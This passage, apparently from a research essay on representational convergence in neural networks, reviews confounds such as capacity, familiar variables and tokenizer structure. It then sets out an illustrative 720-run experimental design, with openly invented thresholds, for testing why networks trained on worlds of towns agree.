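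Networks may also agree because they are too small to represent an unusual solution. If a network can store only two numbers per town, it may have few options besides arranging the ring as a circle. Experimenters should give some networks enough capacity to memorise every answer separately, as in the pixel game's long list, and check whether agreement persists. If agreement falls as networks grow, the smaller ones probably agreed because they lacked capacity.

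Synthetic worlds tend to be built from variables that people already find natural, such as positions, angles and independent bits. The tasks are usually simple in those variables too, and Zhang and colleagues prove that a learner recovers the variables under that condition. A fairer sample would include randomly generated worlds, like the random finite-state machines that Someya and colleagues used. Experimenters could also write tasks that are simple in a scrambled version of the variables and check whether the representations follow the tasks or the familiar variables.

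Input formats can also carry structure. If neighbouring towns have similar code numbers, a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, may give those numbers a piece in common. Swapping the code numbers among the towns removes this cause, provided each network has a different swap and keeps it throughout its data.

Finally, a few architectures can't represent all architectures. If four drawn at random all agreed, that would still be consistent, at the usual 5% level, with only 47% of all architectures agreeing, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. In practice, researchers don't choose architectures at random. Teney and colleagues suggest that components such as ReLU became popular because they suit real data, so popular architectures probably share more biases than architectures in general do. Testing a deliberately unusual design therefore helps more than testing another standard one.

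### An illustrative design with 720 runs

The following design is an illustration, with invented thresholds. It uses 200 towns and sentences about the distances between them.

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| World (4) | Ring; ring with every second pair of opposite towns exchanged; line in random order; random table of distances |
| Alteration (3) | None; different random names for every network; a random answer in every sentence |
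| Architecture (4) | Transformer; recurrent network; convolutional network; fully connected network with sine activations |
| Objective (3) | Predict the next piece of text; fill in a hidden piece; match the two halves of a sentence |
| Seed (5) | Five separate seeds for each combination |

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 720 runs. Exchanging the opposite towns changes 10,000 of the 19,900 distances but leaves every town with the same mix of distances. Perfectly circular representations of the two rings would have a linear CKA of 0, though each town would keep four of its ten nearest neighbours. The random table assigns the first ring's distances to random pairs of towns, so a network can only memorise them. With random answers, both rings and the table are statistically identical, so any remaining difference among these three worlds must come from chance or a mistake.

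The world contrast uses the 240 unaltered runs. Among pairs of these runs, 3,600 share a world but differ in both architecture and objective, and 10,800 differ in world, architecture and objective. The main score is calibrated linear CKA. Neighbour overlap serves as a second score because the right measure remains an open question, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges. All comparisons match the networks on loss, or on training accuracy when they involve the random table.

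Because all 720 runs use gradient descent, two small additions are necessary. The first is to train a small network on twelve-town versions of the four worlds, by gradient descent and by evolutionary search, with five seeds for each combination of world and method, which adds 40 runs. The second is to repeat the sine network's runs on the first ring with several values of Teney and colleagues' constant.

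| Explanation | Result in its favour | Result against it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | World contrast of at least 0.30 between every two of the rings and the line, and every architecture follows the exchange of towns | World contrast below 0.10 |
| Architecture or objective | Learner contrast of at least 0.30 when networks share either one | Learner contrast below 0.10 for both |
| Shared names | Giving each network its own names at least halves agreement | Agreement changes by less than 0.05 |
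| Word frequencies and sentence form | Agreement stays above the untrained baseline when answers are random | Agreement falls to that baseline |
| Natural latents | Different learners agree at least 0.20 more on the rings than on the random table | They agree no more on the rings |
| Gradient descent | Evolved networks agree with trained ones at least 0.20 less than trained ones agree with each other | The difference is below 0.05 |
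| Shared simplicity bias | The sine network changes its order of towns as the constant changes, with equal accuracy on new questions | It keeps the road order at every setting that reaches that accuracy |

Several explanations could be right at once, and results between the thresholds would leave an explanation undecided. The most informative combination would be a large world contrast and a sine network that changes its order. In that case, the structure of the world would determine which solutions are possible, and the learners' shared bias would determine which of these they agree on. If the alternative order also required no more data or computation, it would be the kind of counterexample that the defender's reply allows.
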